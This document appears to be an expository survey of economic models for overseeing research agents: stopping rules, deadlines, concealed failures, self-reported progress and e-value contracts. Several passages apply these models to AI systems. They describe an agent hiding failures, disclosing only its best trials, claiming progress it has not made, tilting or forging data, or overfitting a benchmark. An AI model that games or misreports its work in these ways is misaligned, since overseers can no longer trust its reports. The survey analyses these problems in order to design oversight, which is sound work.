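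The rule can also be stated as a deadline. Starting from even odds, the Principal waits up to five months for a first success. Each success before the deadline multiplies the odds by five and extends the deadline by four months. A good project succeeds every two months on average and usually stays ahead of its deadline, while a bad one succeeds once every ten months and lasts about eight and a half months on average.

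Inconclusive news matters more when several laboratories work on the same problem and see one another's results. At ψ = 0.5, two laboratories that acted as one would search until the belief fell to 0.105, while one alone would stop at 0.147, because each trial informs both of them. If they act separately, each free-rides on the other's trials and they do too little research, as in the exponential model.

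Bolton and Harris also found an encouragement effect, which works in the other direction. A laboratory may continue at a belief where it would give up if alone, because a good result could bring the others back to work, and it would then learn from their trials.

Keller and Rady show that when breakthroughs are inconclusive, at least one player keeps searching at beliefs below the cutoff where a lone player would stop, in every equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the current belief. This effect disappears when breakthroughs are conclusive. A player can bring the others back only by succeeding, but after a conclusive success nobody has anything left to learn, so their return is worth nothing to that player.

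The size of the encouragement effect depends on the case. In a five-player example from Hörner and colleagues, most of the news comes from inconclusive breakthroughs and a little from a Brownian signal. A lone player stops at a belief of 0.45, and five cooperating players stop at 0.27. In the symmetric equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the belief, the five stop at 0.40, so encouragement closes less than a third of the gap. They also slow their research well before the belief falls to 0.40.

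Players do better when they can also react to one another's past behaviour, especially if progress is a noisy stream. Hörner and colleagues prove that whenever payoffs include an informative Brownian part, such players can come arbitrarily close to full cooperation, provided that they can revise their decisions often enough. They keep each other contributing by threatening that everyone will stop if anyone does. A good result in Brownian news raises the belief only slightly, so the others are still willing to carry out the threat. After a conclusive breakthrough, everyone wants to continue even if someone has shirked, so the threat is not credible. As a result, when all good news comes as conclusive breakthroughs, no equilibrium sustains research below the lone cutoff.

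This result shows that such an arrangement is possible, but people may not reach it. In a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein on the conclusive version of the game, which Hörner and colleagues cite, the subjects took turns doing the research instead of playing the best equilibrium.

### An Agent that prefers to continue

So far, whoever did the research also decided when to stop. Guo separates the two roles. The Agent knows more than the Principal about the project's prospects. It also values success more, so with the same belief it would search for longer than the Principal would. Guo suggests that this bias may arise because the Principal has other uses for the resources or is responsible for many projects, or because a success could advance the Agent's career. The Principal cannot pay the Agent and can only limit what it does.

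Suppose each catalyst success is worth 12 to the Agent and 6 to the Principal, and both value the safe arm at 1 a month. News again comes as conclusive breakthroughs. The Principal's cutoff is 1/13, as before, and the Agent's is 1/31. Starting from the same belief, the Agent would always continue 1.8 months longer than the Principal would like.

The Principal does not know the Agent's starting belief and considers all values from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely. Asking the Agent would not help, because an Agent with a low belief would claim a higher one to get more time.

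Guo shows that, under a condition on how the possible starting beliefs are distributed, the best rule is a single deadline, set at the time when an Agent with starting belief θ* would choose to stop. An Agent with a lower belief may stop whenever it likes, but a more optimistic one gets no extra time. The Principal sets θ* so that she would choose the same deadline herself if she knew only that the Agent's belief was at least θ*. In the example, the condition holds, θ* is 0.35 and the deadline is 5.6 months.

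| Agent's starting belief | Months the Agent would choose | Months the Principal would choose | Months under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.35 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.50 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.65 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.80 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 5.6 |

The rule gives weak projects too much time and the strongest too little. The Principal accepts both errors because a later deadline would let the middling Agents continue for longer, and an earlier one would cut off even more good projects.

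Guo proves that the Principal would not change her mind as the deadline approaches, even though an Agent that is still working must be fairly optimistic. Before the deadline, some pessimistic Agents are still working, and it is worth waiting for them to reveal themselves by stopping. At the deadline, all the Agents with beliefs above 0.35 are still working, and she cannot tell them apart. By the definition of θ*, this is when she would choose to stop, so the rule needs no binding promise. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that this depends on the direction of the bias. If the Agent would rather stop too early, the best contract requires commitment.

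With conclusive news, the first success removes the deadline for good. If bad projects can also succeed, each success only postpones it. The Principal starts with a belief of θ*, updates it from the public record as if the Agent had no private information, and ends the project when the belief reaches the Agent's own cutoff. If good projects succeed 0.5 times a month and bad ones 0.1 times, each success again postpones the deadline by four months. Guo advises giving the Agent full freedom until the deadline and none after it. The talk cites Google Wave, a heavily promoted product that Google cancelled in 2010 after it missed executives' goals.

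The size of the bias determines how useful the Agent's knowledge is to the Principal. If a success were worth three times as much to the Agent as to the Principal, θ* would fall to 0.2, the bottom of the range. Every Agent would then want to run up to any deadline the Principal could sensibly set, so the Principal would do best to ignore what the Agent knows and set a deadline of just under five months. The same holds for an AI system whose training rewards success and doesn't penalize computing time, because it would never choose to stop.

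### Reducing a policy to two numbers

Guo's proof does not depend on news arriving as breakthroughs. A policy can be very complicated, since it specifies what to do after every possible history. But only two features of it affect the payoffs. One is w1, the discounted share of resources that the policy devotes to the project if the project is good, and the other is w0, the same share if it is bad. For a starting belief p, the expected payoff is

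s + p(m1 − s)w1 − (1 − p)(s − m0)w0.

The pair (w1, w0) is (0, 0) if the project never starts and (1, 1) if it never stops. A Principal who knew the truth would choose (1, 0). With conclusive breakthroughs, the best plan for the catalyst at a belief of 0.5 gives (0.95, 0.39), and the formula gives 1.75, as before.

The Principal's problem is then to choose which points in a square the Agent may pick from. Time no longer enters the problem, and the way news arrives matters only because it determines which points are feasible. In the Brownian version, the best plan gives (0.93, 0.60) at ψ = 0.5 and (0.96, 0.87) at ψ = 0.2. As the noise grows, most of the loss comes from resources spent on bad projects.

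Guo extends the cutoff rule in this way to all the Lévy processes that Cohen and Solan cover, including Brownian ones. In the example, θ* is still 0.35, because it depends only on the two parties' preferences and the range of possible starting beliefs. Instead of a deadline, the Agent now has a limit on how far total earnings can fall behind the line that rises by 1.5 a month. At ψ = 0.5, the Agent must stop when they are 25 behind. A Principal who did the work herself, starting from a belief of 0.5, would stop at 21 behind. The stopping date depends on each month's results, so nobody can write it into a contract in advance.

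In this extension, the Agent's actions and the project's outcomes remain public. The Agent's only private information is about its starting belief. The Principal needs the complete record, including the poor months and the time spent on the project, to keep the running belief. If she sees only the Agent's best score, she cannot calculate how far behind the project is. The rule allows for an Agent that is too eager to continue, but only if it cannot hide or alter results.

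### Hidden effort and private successes

Halac and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. Their Agent can shirk unseen and privately knows whether its ability is high or low, though the Principal can now use payments. News again comes as a conclusive breakthrough. They find that neither hidden effort nor hidden ability does harm on its own. If the Principal knows the Agent's ability, she can in effect sell the project to the Agent, which pays a fee in advance, keeps the full value of any success and so has an incentive to work for the right length of time. If she can see the Agent's effort, she can pay for each month of work.

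When an Agent's ability and effort are both hidden, a capable Agent can take the contract meant for a less capable one and profit from it, because it is more likely to succeed. The Principal reduces that profit by ending the weaker Agent's contract early, sometimes before any work begins. The capable Agent still works for the efficient length of time. A more able pool of Agents can produce fewer successes, because the Principal may respond by shortening the weaker Agent's contract further.

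The bonus must also compensate for the Agent's growing pessimism. Suppose a month of work costs the Agent 1. In the first month of the catalyst project, the chance of a success is about 20%, so a bonus of 5 would cover the cost. In the fifth month, after four without a success, the chance is below 5%, so the bonus has to be about 21.

Selling the project to the Agent requires that the Agent can pay for it. Halac and colleagues study a version without discounting in which the Agent cannot make payments. In that version, Agents of both abilities earn more than their costs and typically stop too early. This fits an AI system better because the system has no money of its own, although a company that sells the system's services could pay for the project.

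The contracts that Halac and colleagues derive still work when the Agent sees successes privately and can verifiably disclose them, though some other contracts that are optimal when successes are public do not. This result depends on success being conclusive, meaning that one verified breakthrough proves the project is good, however many failures the Agent has not disclosed.

A verified score from a noisy process does not have this property. Suppose the Agent on a bad project runs two independent trials a month, each with an average of 0 and noise of 6, and discloses only the better one. Every score it discloses is genuine and would pass an audit. The disclosed scores average 3.4 a month, more than the 3 that a good project averages when the Agent reports everything.

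## What changes when only failures are informative?

Some research never produces a decisive success. A new method may appear to work from the first day, without anyone knowing whether it will keep working. Each replication or stress test it passes slightly raises confidence in it, but one failure can be conclusive. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) gives two more examples: a conjecture that a counterexample would refute and a prototype that may have a fatal flaw.

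Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, reverse the exponential bandit so that news comes from failures instead of breakthroughs. Their example is Airbus, which went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries came under suspicion for a series of fires on Boeing's 787.

### A catalyst that works until it breaks

Suppose the Agent has found a catalyst and the firm has begun to use it. The catalyst brings in a steady 3 a month whether it is good or bad. Only a bad one breaks down, at random times and at a rate of λ = 0.5 a month, and each breakdown costs the firm 6. A bad catalyst therefore earns nothing on average, while the old process, the safe arm, still earns 1 a month.

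Only bad projects break down, so a short stretch of silence is slightly more likely if the project is good. Bayes' rule gives

dp = λp(1 − p)dt,

which is the breakthrough formula with the sign reversed. The odds that the project is good now double about every six weeks instead of halving. Five silent months raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.92, whereas in the breakthrough model they lower it to 0.08. A breakdown sends the belief to 0 at once.

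Since silence only makes the firm more confident, a firm that is willing to start will continue until something breaks. If the project is bad, it earns nothing on average until the first breakdown and 1 a month afterwards. With discounting, that later income is worth λ/(r + λ), or five sixths, of what the safe arm would earn from today. The plan is therefore worth

3p + (5/6)(1 − p)

a month, which exceeds 1 when p is above 1/13. That is the same cutoff as in the breakthrough model, and the two formulas agree for any values of the payoffs and rates. But the cutoff now matters only on the first day, when the firm decides whether to start.

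At a starting belief of 0.5, the plan is worth 1.92 a month, compared with 1.75 when the news comes as breakthroughs. The firm never drops a good project, and it drops a bad one after two months on average instead of five.

The value of the plan is also linear in the belief, so it has a kink at the cutoff, where it meets the safe payoff. With Brownian news, the slope there had to be zero. Keller and Rady attribute the difference to what happens just after a trial begins at the cutoff. If no breakdown occurs, the belief moves away from the stopping region, so a Principal who starts at the cutoff continues until a breakdown. When news comes as breakthroughs, the belief moves into the stopping region if none occurs.

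The absence of failures is evidence that a project is good only if somebody is running tests that a bad project could fail. Suppose a bad method would fail each replication with probability 0.4. Five successful replications raise the belief that the method is good from 0.5 to 0.93, but five years without a replication attempt leave it at 0.5.

A good project may also fail occasionally. If good catalysts broke down at a rate of 0.1 a month, each breakdown would divide the odds by five, cancelling the effect of about four months without one. A breakdown after five months without any would lower the belief from 0.88 to 0.60, and the firm might well continue. Keller and Rady show that the best policy is still a cutoff, though the cutoff no longer has an explicit formula.

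### Several laboratories

Suppose two laboratories can each try the catalyst and see the other's breakdowns. If they decided jointly, they would work at any belief above 0.043 whichever kind of news the project produced, but the kind of news matters when they decide separately.

With conclusive breakthroughs, the two laboratories do no research at beliefs below 0.077, the point at which a lone laboratory would stop. With breakdowns, in the symmetric equilibrium, they are willing to start at any belief above 0.063. A laboratory that tries the catalyst for a while without a breakdown makes the other more optimistic and may lead it to start too. This is the encouragement effect again, and it works here because both laboratories still have something to learn after a period without a breakdown, unlike after a conclusive breakthrough.

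Free-riding also happens at a different time. With breakdowns, each laboratory holds back at beliefs between 0.063 and 0.214, hoping that the other will do the testing. Above 0.214 both work at full capacity, as they would if they cooperated, so two laboratories that start at 0.5 lose nothing by acting separately. With breakthroughs, free-riding begins as the belief falls, so it affects every project that goes long enough without a breakthrough.

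A laboratory that waits for another to test first can even end up worse off than the one that tests. In one equilibrium that Keller and Rady construct, one laboratory tests first, when the belief is low, and the other takes over if no breakdown occurs. The second laboratory does worse because all it gains from the absence of breakdowns is its own turn to test.

The effect of hiding effort also reverses, according to Hörner and Skrzypacz. If partners who are waiting for a breakthrough see one of them shirk, they treat the lack of success as weaker evidence against the project. They stay more optimistic and work harder later, which rewards the shirker, so partners work more when effort is hidden. With breakdowns, seeing someone shirk makes the absence of failures weaker evidence for the project. The others become more pessimistic and work less. That prospect discourages shirking, so partners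 work less when effort is hidden.

### An Agent that keeps quiet

A project in the breakthrough model ends unless someone reports a success, while a project in the breakdown model continues unless someone reports a failure. An Agent that wants to continue would have to fabricate a success in the breakthrough model, but in the breakdown model it can say nothing. A deadline like Guo's would be a poor remedy, because it would end the projects with the longest clean records.

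Suppose the firm cannot trace its losses to the catalyst and learns of a breakdown only if the Agent reports it. If the Agent suppresses four breakdowns in five, the firm learns of breakdowns from a bad project at a rate of 0.1 a month instead of 0.5.

| Months without a reported failure | Belief if the Agent reports every failure | Justified belief if it hides four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
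| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

A firm that trusted the record would build a factory after 4.4 months, when its belief that the project was good reached 0.9. About 39% of the projects that got that far would be bad, not the 10% the firm expected. If it knew how much the Agent was hiding, it would wait 22 months.

Bad projects would also last ten months on average instead of two, and the plan would be worth 1.75 a month instead of 1.92. An Agent that reported everything but ran only a fifth of the tests would leave the firm with the same justified beliefs. Checking the Agent's reports for honesty would not reveal this problem, because every report would be true.

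### When the Principal expects failures to go missing

A Principal who suspects concealment will interpret a lack of visible failures differently, and the Agent will take that into account. *A Dynamic Model of Censorship* (Sun, 2019) analyzes this interaction. The Agent knows whether its project is good and earns a wage until the Principal dismisses it. It can hide each failure at a cost. The Principal sees any failure the Agent doesn't hide, and such failures are genuine, but nobody can verify that there were no others.

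In Sun's model, failures are informative but don't directly reduce the Principal's payoff, and a good project also produces public successes. To adapt the catalyst example to this model, suppose a good project succeeds on average once every ten months, with each success worth 30, and a bad one fails on average once every two months. If the Agent hid nothing, five months without news would raise the Principal's belief that the project is good from 0.5 to 0.88. If the Agent hid every failure, the Principal could learn only from the lack of successes, and the belief would fall to 0.38.

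If the Principal always treated silence as good news, an Agent with a bad project could keep its job forever by hiding every failure, and silence would no longer be good news. In Sun's equilibrium, the Agent hides every failure at first, and the belief drifts down for about 14 months until it reaches 0.2. From then on, the Agent hides four in five failures. Visible failures from a bad project now arrive as often as successes from a good one, so silence no longer changes the belief, and the Principal dismisses the Agent at a random time.

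Concealment raises the Principal's cutoff from 0.077 to 0.2 and lowers the value of her plan from 1.92 to 1.56 a month. Both are then what they would be if failures were invisible. An Agent with a good project also loses, because it can't prove that it has nothing to hide and may lose its job after a run of bad luck.

Making concealment costly enough would prevent all this. An Agent that hid every failure would earn its wage w for ever but bear the cost c for each failure, so hiding failures is worthwhile only if c is below w/(r + λ). With the catalyst's figures, that threshold is 1.67 months' pay. A log that the Agent couldn't edit might raise the cost enough.

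Hiding failures can do some good when good projects also fail. The published version of *A dynamic model of censorship* (Sun, 2024) shows that an Agent with a good project has more reason to hide a failure, because it expects to keep its job longer and to have fewer failures to hide later. At intermediate beliefs, it may be the only kind of Agent for which hiding is worth the cost. Any failure the Principal sees then proves the project is bad, and she no longer dismisses good Agents for bad luck. This requires that the cost be neither too high nor too low and that the Agent know whether its project is good. If an AI system lacked this information, or could delete failed runs at no cost, hiding failures would not separate good projects from bad in this way.

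Concealment can also weaken the incentive to improve the project. Hauser's *Censorship and reputation* studies a firm that can invest in quality and censor bad news about it. According to Sun, cheap censorship crowds out the investment and can leave the firm worse off.

### Paying the Agent to look for failures

Kuvalekar and Ravi study an Agent that divides its time between searching for conclusive good news and searching for conclusive bad news, and that earns a wage while the project lasts. Everyone sees the results and how the Agent divides its time, but a contract cannot specify that division.

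If an Agent that finds a fatal flaw loses its job but faces no other penalty, it searches for good news until the belief has fallen almost to the point where the Principal would end the project. Then it starts looking for flaws, but only enough to hold the belief steady. If both kinds of news would arrive at the same rate, it spends half its time on each. Finding no flaws then exactly offsets finding no successes, and the project continues until the Agent finds one or the other.

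The Principal might do better if she couldn't see how the Agent spent its time. The Agent would then search only for good news until she dismissed it, and she prefers that outcome to a project that hovers at the cutoff.

Paying for bad news changes the Agent's behaviour only if the payment at least matches the wages the Agent gives up. The best contract therefore pays the present value of the wage for a success, and either the same amount or nothing for a failure. At a discount rate of 0.1 a month, that present value is ten months' pay. If the two payments are equal, the Agent doesn't mind which kind of news it finds, so the Principal can have it look for flaws when the belief is low and for successes when the belief is high. For an AI system, the equivalent might be training that scores a sound negative result as highly as a positive one.

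The Principal can be right to offer a payment for failure on a promising project but not on a doubtful one, because she expects to pay it less often when she starts out optimistic.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives a different reason for rewarding failure. In its two-period model, the Agent chooses between a familiar method and a new one, and the Principal can see the outcomes but not which method produced them. If she paid for early success, the Agent would choose the familiar method because it is more likely to work immediately. The best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for later success. Manso adds that the Agent needs job security and prompt feedback on its performance. A laboratory experiment cited in *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) also found that combining rewards for failure and success can encourage innovation.

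In the model of Khalil and colleagues, the payment helps the Principal find out what the Agent knows. The Agent looks for a cheaper way to make a product, then makes it whether or not the search succeeded. It knows more than the Principal about its chances of success. Failure here means that the whole search passed without a success. Everyone can see whether the search succeeded, but the Principal can't tell whether the Agent tried.

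Suppose one Agent thinks its project has an 80% chance of being good and another thinks 20%. If both work for five months and a good project succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a month, the optimist has a 27% chance of failing and the pessimist an 82% chance. A payment for failure is therefore worth three times as much to the pessimist, and the Principal can put it in the pessimist's contract without making that contract very attractive to the optimist. If even a good project had only a 20% chance of success, the chances of failure would be 84% and 96%, and the payment would hardly separate the two Agents. Khalil and colleagues find that rewarding failure can be optimal when experiments are accurate and the Agent's private knowledge matters a great deal. The reward for success must still be larger, or the Agent would fail on purpose.

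Paying for failure is riskier if the Agent can invent one. Kuvalekar and Ravi mention fabricated bad news and sabotage but set them aside. The Principal can safely pay for a counterexample to a conjecture, because anyone can check it, but not for a failed replication, which the Agent could have produced by working carelessly. In a model by Gerardi and Maestri that Khalil and colleagues describe, nobody can verify a report when the Agent makes it, so the Principal pays for a reported failure only if it later proves correct. That works only if the truth is eventually revealed, and after a reported failure the Principal may well have ended the project that would have revealed it.

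## How can partial results be rewarded before the outcome is known?

A long project usually produces partial results well before anyone can tell whether it will succeed. Paying for them early keeps the Agent working but also gives it a reason to claim progress it hasn't made. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. They show that a Principal who can't check such reports can still write a contract that makes them honest and useful.

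### Progress that only the Agent sees

Suppose the catalyst project has two stages. The Agent must find a compound that works in the laboratory and then make it work at industrial scale. Only the Agent knows when it has passed the first stage, but everyone sees when the catalyst is finished. Unlike in the bandit models, both parties know from the start that the project is good, and neither discounts the future.

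While the Agent works, each stage succeeds at a rate of λ = 0.5 a month. Running the project costs the Principal c = 1 a month, and the finished catalyst is worth Π = 26 to her. The Agent can secretly divert the monthly budget to its own purposes, which gains it 1 a month but stops progress. It has no money, so she can't fine it.

If the project had only one stage, the best contract would be a deadline of just under five months and a bonus that shrinks as time passes. With two stages, a single deadline works badly. An Agent that has made no progress with Δ months left needs two breakthroughs in that time, and the chance of getting them is

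1 − e^(−λΔ)(1 + λΔ).

With a month left, this is 9%, so the bonus would have to be about 11 for the Agent to expect to earn as much by working to the end as by diverting the money. With a week left, the bonus would have to be more than 26, which is what the catalyst is worth. The Agent therefore stops working before the deadline. The Principal would like to end the project then, but if she dismissed any Agent that admitted it had made no progress, none would admit it.

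With the figures above, the best contract in the model has the Principal fund the project for 4.9 months without asking for a report. If the Agent finishes in that time, it receives a bonus, which is larger the sooner it finishes. At 4.9 months, the soft deadline, the Principal asks whether the Agent has passed the first stage.

An Agent that answers yes gets another 2.5 months, a hard deadline, and earns a bonus only if it finishes the catalyst by then. An Agent that answers no goes on probation, during which the Principal may cancel the project at any moment, at a constant rate of 0.39 a month. If it reports a breakthrough before she cancels, it gets the same 2.5 months to finish. The length h of the hard deadline solves

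(2 + λh)e^(−λh) = (λΠ − 2c)/(λΠ − c),

and the cancellation rate is 1/h.

An Agent with no progress gains nothing by lying. If it falsely claims progress, its best plan is to divert the budget for 2.5 months, which is worth 2.5. If it tells the truth, it can expect 2.5 months of probation, which is also worth 2.5 on average, whether it diverts the budget or works and earns the bonuses. An Agent that has passed the first stage prefers to report it, because it then has a 72% chance of finishing in the time allowed, while staying silent would risk cancellation.

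The Principal could also get the Agent to answer no honestly by offering 2.5 in severance pay. Probation is better for her because the Agent keeps working, and in this example it finishes the catalyst 40% of the time. Overall, 89% of projects are completed. The Principal expects to earn 12.0 and the Agent 7.4.

Green and Taylor show that the Principal gains by making reports slightly costly to file, even if a false report costs no more than a true one. The cost makes lying less attractive at the soft deadline, and an Agent that finishes early never incurs it. But the Principal would lose by preventing the Agent from seeing its own progress, because she could no longer tell which projects to cancel.

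The contract depends on the sponsor being willing to cancel at random. In the example, a project on probation is still worth 6.0 to her on average, so she has a reason to let it continue when she is due to cancel it. Green and Taylor assume she can commit to cancelling, perhaps by secretly drawing a cancellation date in advance. In Feng, Westerfield and colleagues' model of projects that can suffer setbacks, a late setback also leads to a random choice between cancelling the project and extending it. If the sponsor can't commit to randomising, she grants more time instead.

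Self-reports are useful here because the Agent's bonus depends on a final result that everyone can see. Green and Taylor leave doubt about whether the project is good out of their model and defer it to later work. In the exponential bandit, an Agent with no progress after five months would have reason to think the project was bad.

### A biased Agent that learns in private

The Agent may instead be reporting on whether the project is good. In *Delegating learning*, Escobar and Zhang (2021) consider a Principal who must decide when to make an irreversible investment and relies on an Agent that is keener to invest. She can't see any of the Agent's evidence or pay the Agent.

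In the catalyst example, the investment could be a factory. Suppose the Agent finds proof at a rate of 0.5 a month, whether the catalyst is good or bad, so finding nothing leaves its belief at 0.5. The factory costs each party 1 if the catalyst is bad, and brings the Principal 3 and the Agent 12 if it is good. Both discount at 0.1 a month. The Agent would build immediately, but the Principal would rather wait for proof.

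If she built as soon as the Agent reported proof that the catalyst was good, the Agent would report proof on the first day. Under the best rule, she therefore waits before building, and the wait is shorter the later the report comes. If a good report comes on the first day, she waits 1.1 months. If it comes at one month, she waits just over two weeks, and if it comes at two months, she builds at once.

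An Agent without proof then has a reason to keep looking. Each extra month it waits before claiming success postpones the factory by less than half a month, and during that month it may discover that the catalyst is bad. The delays shrink just fast enough for this chance of avoiding a loss to make waiting worthwhile.

At two months, the Principal builds even without proof, unless the Agent has reported that the catalyst is bad. Under this plan, about 27% of the factories she builds are for bad catalysts, compared with half if she built immediately. The plan is worth 1.12 to her, while building immediately is worth 1.00 and seeing the evidence herself would be worth 1.25. A later deadline would give her better information, but she would have to lengthen every earlier delay so that the Agent would still report honestly.

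The best rule sometimes has no deadline. If proof of a good project arrives faster than proof of a bad one, an Agent that finds nothing gradually becomes more pessimistic. Eventually the Agent, like the Principal, prefers to wait for proof, and from then on the Principal can act on good reports immediately. Escobar and Zhang suggest that such a long process suits a drug regulator, for which approving a harmful drug is a very serious mistake.

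In Guo's model, where all results are public, a conclusive success leads to full investment at once. In Escobar and Zhang's model, the Principal delays even when both parties would agree to invest if she could see the evidence. This rule depends on the Agent losing something from a bad investment. An AI system that lost nothing would have no reason to keep looking or to report bad news, however she set the delays. A bonus for good news wouldn't help either. Escobar and Zhang note that it makes the incentive problem worse if the Agent can't be made to pay for anything.

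### A running score of evidence

Rewarding good news is safer when the payment depends on public data instead of the Agent's claims. The data may still be noisy, so the Principal needs a measure of evidence that rarely becomes large by chance.

Suppose the Agent has written a new program for proposing catalysts. In each trial, a chemist makes one compound proposed by the new program and one proposed by the old, and records which works better. The null hypothesis is that the new program is no improvement, in which case it wins each trial with a probability of at most one half.

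A gambler who doubts the null hypothesis starts with 1 and, before every trial, bets 40% of the money in hand on the new program at even odds. A win for the new program multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a loss multiplies it by 0.6. If the program wins half the time, the average multiplier is

0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1,

so the gambler makes no profit on average. Becoming rich is therefore evidence that the program is better.

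The gambler's money after a fixed number of trials is an example of an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is at most 5%, because a larger chance would push the expected value above 1.

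The multipliers in the example are likelihood ratios. A program that wins 70% of the time is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely to win a trial as one that wins half the time, and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely to lose it. If the true win rate is 70%, the gambler typically needs about 30 trials to reach 10 and nearly 60 to reach 100.

An e-process extends the idea to accumulating evidence. It is a running score that gives an e-value whenever one stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only what has happened so far. The gambler's money has this property because no rule for when to quit can make fair bets profitable.

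Ville's inequality follows from this. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. If the gambler stops when the score first reaches a, the expected final score is at most 1. It is also at least a times the chance of reaching a, so that chance is at most 1/a. For the same reason, a bad project in the Brownian example had at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever raising its odds from even to 19 to 1.

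The more familiar p-value generally gives no such protection to someone who checks it after every trial. E-values are also easier to combine. Ramdas and Wang explain that if a promising result prompts a second team to run its own study, that team can still multiply its e-value by the first team's. However, tests may detect fewer real effects if users simply replace p-values with standard e-values.

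### When an ineffective project can make a profit

A statistically sound test can still attract worthless projects. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that knows its drug doesn't work. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of being approved. If approval brings $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and runs the trial.

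An effective drug passes the same trial 80% of the time. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and companies ran trials on all of them, 56% of the approved drugs wouldn't work, even though only 5% of ineffective drugs pass the trial.

Bates and colleagues prevent this by tying the reward to the cost of entry. An Agent pays C to run the trial, and the reward must average at most C for every ineffective project. In other words, the reward divided by C must be an e-value. An Agent that cares only about average profit expects to make C(E − 1), where E is the expected e-value. As *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) points out, the same expectation determines both whether the test is valid and whether entering is profitable. In the billion-dollar example, the permitted rate of false approvals would be 1%.

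This rule suits a Principal who doesn't know how many projects are worthless. If nearly all were, any contract that let agents profit from worthless projects would attract those projects and lose her money. Bates and colleagues prove that the contracts with the best worst-case payoff for her are exactly those that keep worthless projects out.

They also apply the calculation to simplified versions of American drug approval, assuming that final trials cost $50 million and approval is worth $10 billion. A company testing a placebo would expect to lose $44 million if approval required two successful trials, but to gain $444 million if it required only one success in two trials, which is a looser standard than the regulator usually applies.

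### Paying at milestones

The drug contract pays once, after a single trial. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies contracts in which evidence accumulates and the Agent can stop at any time. It requires that no ineffective project have an expected profit, whatever stopping rule the Agent uses. If the Principal pays at the end, a contract meets this requirement exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. The proof is short because an e-process is defined by almost the same condition.

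Payments along the way need more care because a running score can fall after a lucky start, and the Principal can't take back money she has already paid. If she raised the Agent's total pay to match each new high, an Agent with an ineffective project could receive far more than the entry cost on average. For example, paying 10 when the score first reached 10 and another 90 when it first reached 100 could cost her an average of 10/10 + 90/100 = 1.9.

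She can instead pay at a few milestones and treat the entry cost as a budget. If the project is ineffective, a payment of r when the score first reaches a costs her at most r/a on average, by Ville's inequality. These r/a amounts must sum to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of 1, she could pay 5 when the score first reaches 10 and 50 when it first reaches 100, since 5/10 + 50/100 = 1.

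| Payment at a score of 10 | Payment at a score of 100 | Budget used | Total paid to a project that reaches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 1 | 28 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 55 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

All four plans give an ineffective project the same limit, but a good project earns more if it waits for stronger evidence. A project that wins 70% of its trials will eventually reach both milestones. Under the third plan, it receives 5 after roughly 30 trials and 50 after nearly 60. The early payment matters to an Agent that is impatient or needs money to continue.

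The Principal can also pay a little at every new high. If A(y) is the total paid by the time the highest score so far is y, as a multiple of the entry cost, the budget condition becomes

∫ A(y)/y² dy ≤ 1,

with the integral running from 1 to infinity. Paying √y − 1 uses the budget exactly. The Agent then receives 2.2 by the time the score reaches 10 and 9 by 100, and the payments continue beyond that.

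The Agent may change the size of its bet before each trial. Chugg and colleagues simulated a project with a true success rate of 70%, testing it against the null hypothesis that the rate was at most 50%. A patient Agent making simple fixed bets earned at least 98% as much as it would have with the best adaptive strategy. When the Agent discounted rewards by 10% per trial and most of the budget went to the last milestone, it earned only 63% as much as the best strategy by using the bet that maximises long-run growth. Betting poorly lowers the Agent's own reward but doesn't weaken the Principal's protection.

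### What the guarantee requires

The contract deters an Agent that knows its project is worthless, but in the bandit models the Agent usually doesn't know. Under the 5 and 50 plan, an Agent that gave its program even a 1% chance of winning 70% of its trials would expect a profit and enter. If the entry cost is a fee that the Principal keeps, the fees from the worthless projects that enter at least cover the rewards for their lucky successes. The Principal may still have to wait a long time while these projects run, and she needs another rule to stop them, such as a cutoff or a limit on the number of trials.

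The Agent must also bear the entry cost. If the Principal pays for the computing time, an AI system that risks nothing profits on average from any payment it might earn by luck. If the system's seller paid the fee for each attempt instead, the seller couldn't run 20 variants for one fee and submit only the luckiest. Bates and colleagues have a version in which the Agent pays for each stage separately and can withdraw some of its winnings, but the maximum number of stages must be known in advance.

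These contracts protect the Principal from luck and selective stopping, as long as the Agent can't manipulate the data. Bates and colleagues state that no hidden action affects the outcome in their model, and Chugg and colleagues assume that each observation comes from the project's true distribution. Suppose an Agent with a worthless program could tilt the chemist's trials so that it won 60% of them instead of 50%. With no limit on the number of trials, its score would have a more than 90% chance of reaching 10. An Agent that could forge the records could reach that score without running any trials.

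## What happens when the agent can inflate a noisy measure?

An Agent can often raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. A ride-hailing company can offer discounts to increase the number of users it reports, and an AI agent can tune a program to the quirks of a benchmark. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies a Principal who knows this may be happening and has to decide when to stop backing the Agent. Its main example is a venture capital firm that finances a start-up and receives regular performance reports from it.

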